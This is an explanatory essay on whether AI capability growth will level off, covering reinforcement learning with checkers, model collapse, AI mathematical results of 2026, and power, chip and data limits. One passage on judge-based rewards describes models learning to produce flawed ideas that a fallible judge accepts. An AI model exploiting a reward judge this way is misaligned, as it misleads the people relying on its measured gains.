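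AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs and already far better than any person. Human data could not have limited AlphaZero, because it trained on none. But board games are an unusually favourable case, because the rules determine who won, games take almost no resources to play, and the opponent always improves at the same rate as the learner.

A language model can search too, by attempting a problem many times. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 256 attempts have a 92% chance of including a correct one. This is only useful if something, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests, can pick out the correct attempt.

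Training on verifiable rewards builds the result of such a search into the model. In a common version, the model makes eight attempts at a problem, and a checker gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. The training program subtracts the group's average from each reward. If one attempt succeeds, the average is 0.125, so the correct attempt scores +0.875 and each wrong one scores -0.125. The program then adjusts the model to make attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. This can work even if nobody knows how to solve the problem, as long as the checker can recognise a solution.

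If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. This is the method's weak point, and it started a long dispute.

### Does this training add abilities?

If training can reward only answers a model already produces, it may just make the model more reliable at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. Researchers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

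Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models did better in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems with 128 attempts at each than the version trained with reinforcement learning.

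For example, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises the chance on one to 90% and lowers it on the other to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only one.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. They concluded that current methods leave a model's reasoning within the limits of its base model. They also found that distillation, in which a model trains on the output of a stronger one, extended those limits. That contrast fits the idea that new ability has to come from new data.

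Later work partly supports them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a small model got wrong before a short period of training but solved afterwards. The base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. But these were easy problems, and the paper reports that longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

The best-known reply is ProRL, a 2025 project that continued reinforcement learning for much longer. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites it for the view that training can uncover reasoning that the base model does not produce even after repeated attempts. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL kept extending what models could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, but levelled off on other tasks.

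Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object to the pass@256 test, which checks whether a model solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly pass. More training on that problem can't raise its score, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower the score on other problems. After training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. However, it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved, which hid the gain in the total score.

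They then designed a training method that concentrates on problems the model is still failing. This is how three versions of the same model did on the 30 problems of AIME 2025:

| Version | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.4% | 53.3% (16 problems) |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 46.7% (14 problems) |
| Training focused on unsolved problems | 9.9% | 63.3% (19 problems) |

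This shows that the decline Yue and colleagues found is avoidable, but it is weak evidence of new abilities. The new method solved three more problems than the base model, and on three other benchmarks it gained at most 0.4 points at 256 attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports three extra AIME problems, using a different method and model. A model may still be able to solve a problem it has failed 256 times. If its chance of success on each attempt is one in a thousand, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

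Part of the dispute comes from the definition of an ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once in unlimited attempts. But a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write a correct proof of any theorem. By this definition training can add almost nothing, but that finding has no practical importance. Yue and colleagues recognise the problem, so they limit their tests to numbers of attempts that people could realistically make.

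It is more useful to ask how far training can raise the chance of success. As in Lohn's multiplication example, a model that nearly always fails can start to succeed most of the time if training on simpler problems makes each step more reliable. For anyone who uses the model, this is a new ability, even if training only improved skills the model already had. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making simple steps reliable enough to combine.

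Experiments on combining skills have given mixed results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both, and their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that training could extend a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had already seen some two-part examples. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models jumped suddenly from complete failure to mastery after researchers first rewarded partial success, but they still did badly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

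*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) offers the best explanation of why the results differ. The researchers trained tiny models from scratch on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so the model should switch to the hammer after the key fails two or three times. The researchers controlled how often the training data showed this switch. Before each run of reinforcement learning, they calculated the expected number of groups of attempts with at least one successful switch.

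The number of successful groups predicted how often runs learned to switch. One run in ten learned it with about 10 successful groups, half did with 35, and nine in ten did with 80. Most runs learned the switch for all nine test puzzles or for none. When the data showed the switch in only one of 232 relevant decisions, every run failed at first, and the training made the switch even rarer. Stopping there would have suggested a ceiling, but with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs succeeded, almost exactly as predicted.

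If the threshold of 35 applied elsewhere, a solution that a model finds once in 10,000 attempts would need about 350,000 attempts in training, which is feasible for short problems. A solution found once in a trillion attempts would need 35 trillion, which isn't feasible. The real threshold will be different for large models, since even changing the training settings moved it. But if the pattern holds, the ceiling depends on the training budget and on how well easier problems prepare the model for harder ones. Human data determine where the model starts, and Ord's figures on the cost of reinforcement learning suggest that a bad start can be very expensive to overcome.

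### Copies of copies

A 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues made the collapse claim well known. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes collapse as a gradual decline that occurs when each model trains on the previous model's output. This happens mainly because every round loses some information about the original data.

Suppose one item in 100 is of a rare kind, and each new model learns from 100 items that the previous model produced. There is a 37% chance that the first batch contains no rare items. If so, no later model has any to learn from. After ten rounds, the chance that the rare kind has disappeared is more than 80%. The models' output becomes more uniform over time, and errors that one model introduces become training data for the next.

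This argument is sound, but it describes a process that developers have no reason to follow. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that the decline stops if developers add synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing the original data. The rare items then stay in every training set, and each new batch is a smaller share of the growing total, so its errors have less effect.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result in which collapse continues even when developers mix real and synthetic data, and says that they may need to add new human data in each round. The web also mixes the two without labels, which makes it harder to keep the original data separate. But these results concern output that goes back into training more or less unfiltered, so they don't imply that a model's skill must stop at the human level. When a checker removes the wrong answers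 first, the new data can be better than what the model normally produces, and reinforcement learning relies on this.

Model collapse is therefore mainly a reason to preserve human data. It would support the view that AI progress is late on the S-curve only if developers ran short of human text and had nothing to check synthetic text against.

### The mathematics of 2026

One clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a model can never exceed its training data, however many problems models still fail to solve. Several came from mathematics in 2026, including the Navier–Stokes solution.

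In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He believed no arrangement could do much better than a square grid, in which the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero. The Decoder quotes mathematician Will Sawin's estimate that this is about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles, which compounds to 22% after 20 doublings. Mathematicians checked the proof, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version in 14,831 lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that assumes only two earlier theorems.

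In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns a set of n on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names positions for three switches and requires at least one of the three to be in its named position. There are 2^n possible settings, and the hypothesis was that the time needed to find one that satisfies every rule, or to show that none exists, must grow exponentially with n. The AI found an algorithm that takes less than exponential time. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked the result in Lean and asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead an outside review, which Impagliazzo and Paturi joined.

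The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it beats trying every setting only if the problem has at least 2^131071 switches or rules, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the algorithm settles a theoretical question that experts had worked on for decades.

These results refute the skill claim in mathematics. Noga Alon, a leading specialist, writes that the AI did what "lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed to do" on Erdős's problem. The results also refute the simplest form of the novelty claim, that a model can only repeat or average what it has read. Most earlier writing on both problems assumed the opposite of these results, so a model that followed the majority view in its data would have given the same answers as Erdős and as Impagliazzo and Paturi.

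It is harder to judge whether the ideas were new. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026), Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural, though far from easy, extension of Erdős's grid. To find it, a mathematician would have had to spend serious time trying to disprove something Erdős believed, think more exotic number systems were worth trying, and know a difficult branch of number theory well. The AI met all three conditions, which few people would have done.

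Timothy Gowers first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture, which he expected to need a major new idea. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, and guesses that this one would need fairly few. He calls this speculation and doubts that we can rely on it for long. Arul Shankar, a number theorist quoted in Physics World, took the same result as proof that models can have original ideas.

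On balance, the unit distance result shows that a model can solve a famous problem by combining existing ideas in ways experts missed. It is weaker evidence that a model can invent a new field or method. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis might be better evidence of that, but it is too recent to say. Impagliazzo found the first version of the proof completely unreadable, and OpenAI's team planned to produce one that people could follow in full.

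### Where nothing can check the answer

The best statement of the remaining worry is Toby Ord's *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), which distinguishes three ways of going beyond known examples. Suppose we have measured the temperature at several points along a straight road. Estimating it between two of those points is interpolation, and estimating it further along the road is extrapolation. Estimating it in the fields on either side is what Ord calls hyperpolation, because the measured points do not vary in that direction.

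Hyperpolation sounds impossible, but sometimes it works. One of Ord's examples is a wavy curve with the formula

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400))

The number 400 looks arbitrary. If we replace it with y², the formula describes circular ripples on a pond, and the original curve is a slice through them at y = -20. The whole pattern is simpler than the slice, which is a good reason to believe in it. Ord thinks that the most creative work in science and art involves finding a simpler, larger pattern in this way, and that AI systems were bad at it. He found it suggestive that no general-purpose model seemed to have produced new results in mathematics or science.

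That observation was reasonable in 2024 but is now out of date. The unit distance disproof looks a little like Ord's example. Erdős's grid corresponds to one number system, and the model treated that system as a special case of a much larger family. But number theorists had already studied the larger family, so we could also describe the disproof as a clever combination of things in the data. Nobody knows how to draw the boundary of everything mathematicians have written. Simple geometric tests don't help either. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that when data have many dimensions, as images and text do, nearly every new example lies outside the range of the old ones, so in that technical sense models almost never merely interpolate.

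Ord's discussion of evolution is more useful for judging where a ceiling might remain. Evolution produces new organisms through random mutations, and the environment then tests them. A language model can easily produce something new by writing unusual combinations of words, but telling which new things are good is much harder. In mathematics, a proof checker does this perfectly. In philosophy, strategy or the arts, the judgment usually comes from a person, or from a model trained on what people have liked before. Such a model is least reliable when an idea is unlike anything in its data.

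Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good, and a judge accepts 90% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. From 1,000 ideas it will accept about one good one and 50 bad ones, so only about 2% of the accepted ideas are good. Generating a million ideas doesn't improve that percentage. If developers train the model with rewards from the same judge, the model will also learn to produce the kinds of bad ideas the judge tends to accept. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that as rewards become less independent of the model, measured gains depend more on such weaknesses in the judge.

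This fits the models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks. Some skills may carry over from subjects where checking is easy. The same survey describes experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than training on worked examples did. It adds that these results don't show that such training produces good reasoning in every subject.

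Slow feedback might also limit how fast a model improves rather than how capable it can become. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts and needs 35 successful groups to learn, people would have to judge about 3,600 attempts. If each judgment took an hour, 100 experts could finish in a week. If each attempt were a new drug that needed a clinical trial, the same training would be far too expensive, and faster chips would help very little.

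## Limits on power, chips and data: turning a ceiling into a date

Human data don't put a fixed ceiling on what a model can learn, but developers could still run short of something they need to train it. The usual candidates are electricity, chips and human-written text. People often point out that one of these is finite and conclude that AI progress will soon flatten. To place AI on an S-curve, though, an argument from a practical limit has to supply four things:

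1. a quantity that AI progress depends on and that can run out or stop growing
2. how much of it there is
3. how fast developers' use of it is growing
4. how capable AI will be when developers reach the limit

Many arguments include only the first, which is compatible with the early, late and absent readings. The second and third together give a date. But choosing between the readings requires the fourth, which is the hardest to estimate.

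### From a limit to a date

If use grows exponentially, the time left is

doubling time × log2(limit / current use)

Suppose the time horizon is 40 hours and doubles every four months, and that some shortage will stop it at 640 hours. It would reach that limit after four doublings, or 16 months. If the true limit is ten times higher, at 6,400 hours, reaching it takes another 3.3 doublings, or 13 months. A tenfold mistake about the limit therefore moves the date by only about a year. But it changes the length of the tasks AI can do by then from about four months of work to more than three years.

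The error in the date is larger for quantities that grow more slowly. The growth rates in the last three rows are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Shift in date from a tenfold error | From a hundredfold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, as in the example | 4 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| Training compute (5× a year) | 5.2 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| Text in training datasets (2.4× a year) | 9.5 months | 32 months | 63 months |
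| Power for the largest training run (2.2× a year) | 10.5 months | 35 months | 70 months |

All of this assumes steady growth. If the doubling time turns out to be eight months instead of four, the wait doubles too.

If a shortage slows progress gradually, along a logistic curve, the formula gives the date when AI is halfway to the limit, not when progress stops. This is because the exponential that matches the curve's early growth, K e^(r(t - t0)), reaches the ceiling K at t0, the curve's inflection point.

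### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

The most thorough estimate of these limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The study concluded that a training run 10,000 times larger, at 2 × 10^29 FLOP, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would limit growth first, followed by chips.

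The first three columns below come from the study. The last column depends on how large training runs are now. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs have continued to grow fivefold a year, they will have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) | When the trend gets there |
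|---|---|---|---|
| Power, spread over several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | Late 2027 to autumn 2030 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | Late 2028 to spring 2031 |
| Data, including images and video | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | Mid-2028 to mid-2033 |
| Delays in moving signals between chips | | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | End of 2030 to early 2033 |

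The estimates of the data limit differ by a factor of more than 3,000, but the dates differ by only five years.

The study does not estimate how capable the models would be. As a rough guide, we can reuse the earlier assumption that the time horizon is proportional to compute raised to the power 1.5, starting from 40 hours now. At the lower power limit, compute grows fourfold and the horizon would reach 320 hours, or about two months of work. At the upper limit, compute grows 400-fold and the horizon would reach 320,000 hours, or 160 years of work. AI would therefore reach year-long tasks only at the upper limit, although the dates are only three years apart.

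### Electricity

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 MW. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, simpler arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 GW. US data centres used about 20 GW in total at the time.

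In August 2025, Epoch AI published a later estimate that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. According to its *AI energy use*, the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, and the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest known site has about 1.1 GW, so at that pace a 6 GW site is about two years away.

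But sites of that size may take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 GW, has a lead time of four to five years. OpenAI's Stargate project should exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was running in April 2026.

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but has trouble getting it to them. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that new power plants waited about five years for a grid connection and that transmission lines typically took ten years to complete. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the US AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028, more than the world's total AI capacity at the end of 2025.

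Developers can get round this by generating their own power, usually from natural gas. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of gas generation at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. To keep the supply reliable, these plants need 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses, and gas turbines are scarce. Developers can also split a training run between sites on different grids. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites, but expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. They can afford new supply too, because Epoch AI expected power to cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030.

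A shortage of power would probably slow AI rather than stop it, because power stations produce more electricity every year. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, or about 25% more each year. If the computing done per unit of energy also keeps growing by 40% a year, as it has recently, total AI compute would grow by about 75% a year. If the time horizon grows as compute to the power of 1.5, it would then double every ten months and go from 40 hours to 2,000 in a little under five years. This growth would be much slower than the recent pace but still exponential.

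The IEA's projection of electricity use by all data centres in 2025 was accurate, although its poor record on solar power might suggest that it is too cautious here as well. AI-focused data centres did use 50% more electricity that year, but the IEA says that bottlenecks have made faster growth before 2030 less likely.

### Chips

In the 2024 study, a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needed almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that one developer could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so the world would need about 100 million by 2030. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world had more than 15 million. If the total keeps tripling every year, as it did in 2025, it will pass 100 million in the autumn of 2027. If it only doubles each year, it will reach that level about a year later. Chip production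 therefore looks likely to be enough for the run that Epoch AI thought feasible.

It already limits how fast compute can grow, though. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly installed AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. Hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

The study identified two bottlenecks: advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The second is now a serious problem. In its April 2026 report, the IEA describes a shortage that developed over the previous six months and expects it to last at least until the end of 2027.

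Manufacturers can respond by building more packaging plants, converting factories that make ordinary memory, and taking capacity from other products. In 2024, Nvidia's H100 chips needed only about 5% of one advanced production line at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Epoch AI calculated that if TSMC devoted all its advanced lines to AI chips, the largest possible training run would rise to between 10^30 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Other chip designs are also adding to the supply. Epoch AI found that the combined computing power of the Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

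### Human-written text

Text is a different kind of limit because developers draw on a stock that hardly grows. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while pre-training compute grows fourfold.

The standard estimate of this stock comes from Epoch AI. The first version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would use up all the high-quality text by 2024. The revised version (2024) moved the most likely date to 2028.

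The revision starts with the number of web pages in Google's index, about 250 billion. An average page has 7,000 bytes of text and a token is about four bytes, so the total is about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, but developers can train on it several times, which Villalobos and colleagues treat as equivalent to having up to five times as much. Together, these adjustments reduce the estimate to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

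The largest datasets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, developers would use the full stock of 300 trillion tokens in 3.9 years. Villalobos and colleagues give an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when this will happen. The interval is wide partly because the growth rate is also uncertain. Developers will use up the stock sooner if they train small models, which are cheap to run, on unusually large amounts of text.

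The two versions of the paper show how a large error in a limit becomes a small error in a date. In 2022 the estimate of high-quality text was about 10 trillion tokens. Researchers then found that well-filtered web pages could be better for training than books and scientific papers, and that repeating text did little harm. The estimate rose thirtyfold as a result, but the date moved by only four years.

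Researchers still rely on the 2024 estimate. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a reason to think that training data are now becoming scarcer than compute. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the leading companies don't publish the size of their datasets. But even if text has begun to run out, this has not slowed AI progress.

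One reason may be that developers can get more out of the same text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as using new text, but the gains then shrink quickly. With too many passes, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

Kim and colleagues found two remedies for this in experiments with 200 million tokens. The first was to penalise large parameter values up to 30 times more strongly than usual, which discourages memorising. With this penalty, larger models always did better, but their error approached a floor of 3.43. The second was to train several models separately and average their predictions, which lowered the floor to 3.27 without any new text. The floor of 3.43 was therefore a limit of one training method, rather than of what a model could learn from those 200 million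 tokens.

They estimated that their best combination of methods was equivalent to having 5.17 times as much text. If that held for the largest models, text would run out almost two years later. Baron and colleagues tested similar methods on 100 million tokens. Using more than about 10^19 FLOP made the results worse with an earlier method, but with theirs the results were still improving at ten times that amount. Both papers used datasets at least 50,000 times smaller than the largest of 2024, so it is uncertain how much of the benefit would remain at full scale.

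Developers can also make models larger without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could provide gains equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off. Images and video might triple the amount of data, though nobody knows how much they would improve a model's use of language.

Models could also write their own training data. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI guessed that producing good enough data for a new model would take about as much compute as training it, doubling the total, though it called this very speculative. When compute grows fivefold a year, that doubling would mean a delay of only about five months.

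### Would AI flatten near human knowledge?

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses limits like these to argue for a particular ceiling. The essay predicts that AI will level off when it reaches our level of knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". Its main premises are:

1. Moore's law is ending, so computing power cannot grow quickly for much longer.
2. Without more data, extra compute and better algorithms make models faster but no better.
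3. Models have already used so much of what people have written that the rest will add little.
4. New knowledge has to come from experiments in the real world, which are slow.

The first premise confuses transistors with computing power. Moore's law has slowed, but Sardari, in *Scaling, Scarcity, and the Physical Reality of AI Progress*, describes it as several trends that happened to coincide for a time. From about 2005, engineers could no longer raise clock speeds without overheating the chip, so they turned to chips that do many calculations at once, which AI training now depends on. Performance per dollar has recently risen by 49% a year, slightly faster than the 41% implied by a doubling every two years. But most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending, so investment is a more immediate limit than physics.

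The second premise is false. Kim et al. and Baron et al. both used extra compute to get better models from a fixed set of text, and reinforcement learning improves models without new human text.

The limit on data doesn't support the essay's conclusion, even on the essay's own numbers. The author supposes that models had used 10% of the internet and all books, and expects only small improvements from the other 90%. But developers normally increase data and model size together, so ten times as much text would support about 100 times as much compute, which is about the size of each jump between the early GPT models. In the comments, the author also relied on Epoch AI's forecast that high-quality text would run out the following year, but Epoch AI has since withdrawn that forecast.

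The fourth premise is the strongest, because slow experiments such as clinical trials do hold back learning. But they limit progress only in subjects that need them, and mathematics and much of programming do not.

Even if all four premises were true, they wouldn't show that the ceiling is at the human level. The essay describes this ceiling as a very intelligent person who can "keep all of human knowledge in their head". No such person exists, and an AI matching that description would be better than any individual at many jobs. The phrase "give or take a magnitude" covers a hundredfold range. If that range applied to the time horizon, AI could cross it in a little over two years, and it could easily include both the early and the absent readings.

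*Slowdown After 2028* makes a more careful argument. It expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, at about the time that natural text runs out. Repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years. The paper expects a long delay only if AI has not reached certain crucial abilities by then, and if reinforcement learning mostly brings out what the base model can already do. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 to 4 months from 40 hours in November 2026, it will reach 2,000 hours in the second half of 2028. The slowdown could therefore come just before or just after AI manages year-long tasks, and the forecast's two-year range is too wide to show which.

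### Balloons and language models

Carlini compares AI to attempts to reach the Moon by building taller towers or flying in a hot-air balloon. A balloon rises only while it is lighter than the air it displaces, and air gets thinner with height. An engineer can therefore estimate how high a balloon can go and show that it will never reach the Moon. This argument meets all four requirements because it limits height, the same quantity we want to know.

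Carlini points out that nobody has found a similar law for language models. Critics name something the models supposedly can't do, then choose a new example when the models do it. Carlini asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to say in advance which achievement would change their mind. In March 2025, Carlini suggested one possible limit, that language models could never produce new knowledge, but the mathematical results of 2026 have ruled that out.

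This is a good reply to people who are certain of a ceiling, but it is weak evidence that there isn't one. The Moon programme stalled without reaching a physical limit, and Carlini still expects some unknown obstacle to stop exponential progress. Physical laws can also limit one technology without limiting its successors. A million vacuum tubes cannot fit into a square inch, but engineers got past that limit by inventing the transistor.

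Physics limits the size of a training run. If a developer trained a model in data centres around the United States, connected by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, signals would take 55 milliseconds to go round the loop. The sites would need two trips to agree on each update to the model, so a 300-day run could include at most about 240 million updates. Epoch AI calculated that this would allow a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, 300 times as large as the one it thought feasible by 2030. Because the speed of light sets this limit, it is fixed for that network and batch size. However, it limits only the amount of computation, and there is no known law for predicting how long a task the resulting model could complete.

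## When new methods or AI-driven research keep the curve from flattening

A shortage of data, power or chips limits what developers can do with existing methods. On the view that the curve won't flatten, AI gets past these limits before they slow progress. This could happen if researchers find a new method each time an old one stops improving, or if AI speeds up AI research faster than the research gets harder.

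### Propellers, jets and a record that stood

In 1939 a German propeller plane set an official airspeed record of 755 km/h. Piston-engined planes have since gone only about 100 km/h faster, but jets replaced them. A jet reached 976 km/h in 1945, and in 1976 the Lockheed SR-71, whose engines worked partly as ramjets at high speed, reached 3,530 km/h. An engineer in 1939 could have correctly judged that propellers were near their limit and still underestimated the future record by a factor of almost five.

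The air speed record doubled about every 17 years between 1945 and 1976, but it hasn't moved in the 50 years since. At the earlier pace it would now be about 28,000 km/h, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit. A faster aircraft was physically possible, because the X-15 rocket plane had reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, though its flights don't count towards the record because a bomber carried it into the air. This supports Astral Codex Ten's view that the record stands partly because nobody wanted a successor badly enough. Someone in 1976 who had counted the earlier replacements would have had good reason to expect another, but would have been wrong.

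AI developers have a stronger motive to look for the next method than aircraft makers had, since customers pay for more capable models and few passengers would pay to cross an ocean at 7,000 km/h. That makes a search likely, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a new method soon.

### What happens when S-curves multiply

Ge and colleagues, whose curve fit placed the inflection point in June 2025, also proved a theorem that assumes AI's ability is the product of several components, each with its own S-curve, and that the inflection points come at regular intervals. Under these assumptions, ability grows exponentially until the first component flattens, then grows at a falling rate as the others flatten one by one, and levels off after the last.

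Percentage growth rates add when quantities multiply. Suppose the time horizon is the product of three components, each of which would double it every 12 months on its own until that component flattens. The horizon doubles every four months while all three are climbing, every six months once one has flattened, and every 12 months once two have, and it stops growing once all three have flattened.

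Growth in this example only ever slows, as it does for any product of ordinary logistic curves. But METR's time horizon sped up in 2024, and Epoch AI found acceleration on three of its four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. Ge and colleagues can account for this because the model they fitted to the data differs slightly from the one in the theorem. In the fitted model, reasoning multiplies the horizon by one plus a boost that starts near zero. Growth can therefore speed up when reasoning arrives, and an acceleration is a sign that a new factor has joined the product.

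The forecast then depends on whether new components keep arriving. Ge and colleagues argue that anyone who extends METR's trend is in effect predicting more breakthroughs. They concede that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade but see no guarantee that this will continue.

The mathematics doesn't determine how long the flat stretches between methods last. Assuming regular spacing simplifies the proof, but Sood and Tellis found no such regularity in the 14 technologies they studied. To see how much the spacing matters, suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and each new method eventually multiplies it by 16, or four doublings.

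| Time between new methods | Average doubling time | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 months | 1.4 years |
| 2 years | 6 months | 2.8 years |
| 5 years | 15 months | 7.1 years |
| No more methods | | Never |

In the last row, the horizon stops at 640 hours even if the current method still has its whole climb ahead of it.

We can't tell from the past which row to use. If we count only large-scale training in 2019 and reasoning models in 2024, the only gap is about five years. If we also count Chinchilla's better balance of data and model size, or training on human ratings, the gaps are much shorter. Astral Codex Ten admits that forecasters don't know how long researchers will keep finding ways around data shortages. New methods could plausibly keep the curve from flattening, but the main evidence is that they have done so until now, as they had for aircraft up to 1976.

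### When AI does the research

AI could shorten the gaps between new methods by doing some of the research itself. Better AI makes researchers more productive, which leads to better AI, but each improvement also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are harder to find.

The research group Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines an extreme case in which AI does all the research and the number of chips never increases. Progress must then come from software, meaning better algorithms, training methods and data. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress speeds up if software efficiency more than doubles each time the total research done so far doubles, and slows down if it less than doubles.

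Suppose each doubling of effort yields 1.5 doublings of efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 1.59 times as much work as the one before (2^(1/1.5)). But the number of AI researchers has doubled in the meantime, so they finish in 79% of the time (1.59/2). If each doubling of effort instead yields only 0.75 doublings of efficiency, the work grows 2.52-fold each time, and twice as many researchers take 26% longer.

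The table gives the number of months each doubling takes if the first one takes six.

| Doubling of software efficiency | 1.5 per doubling of effort | 1 per doubling of effort | 0.75 per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Third | 3.8 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 6.0 | 15.1 |
| Tenth | 0.75 | 6.0 | 48.0 |
| All ten | 26 | 60 | 210 |

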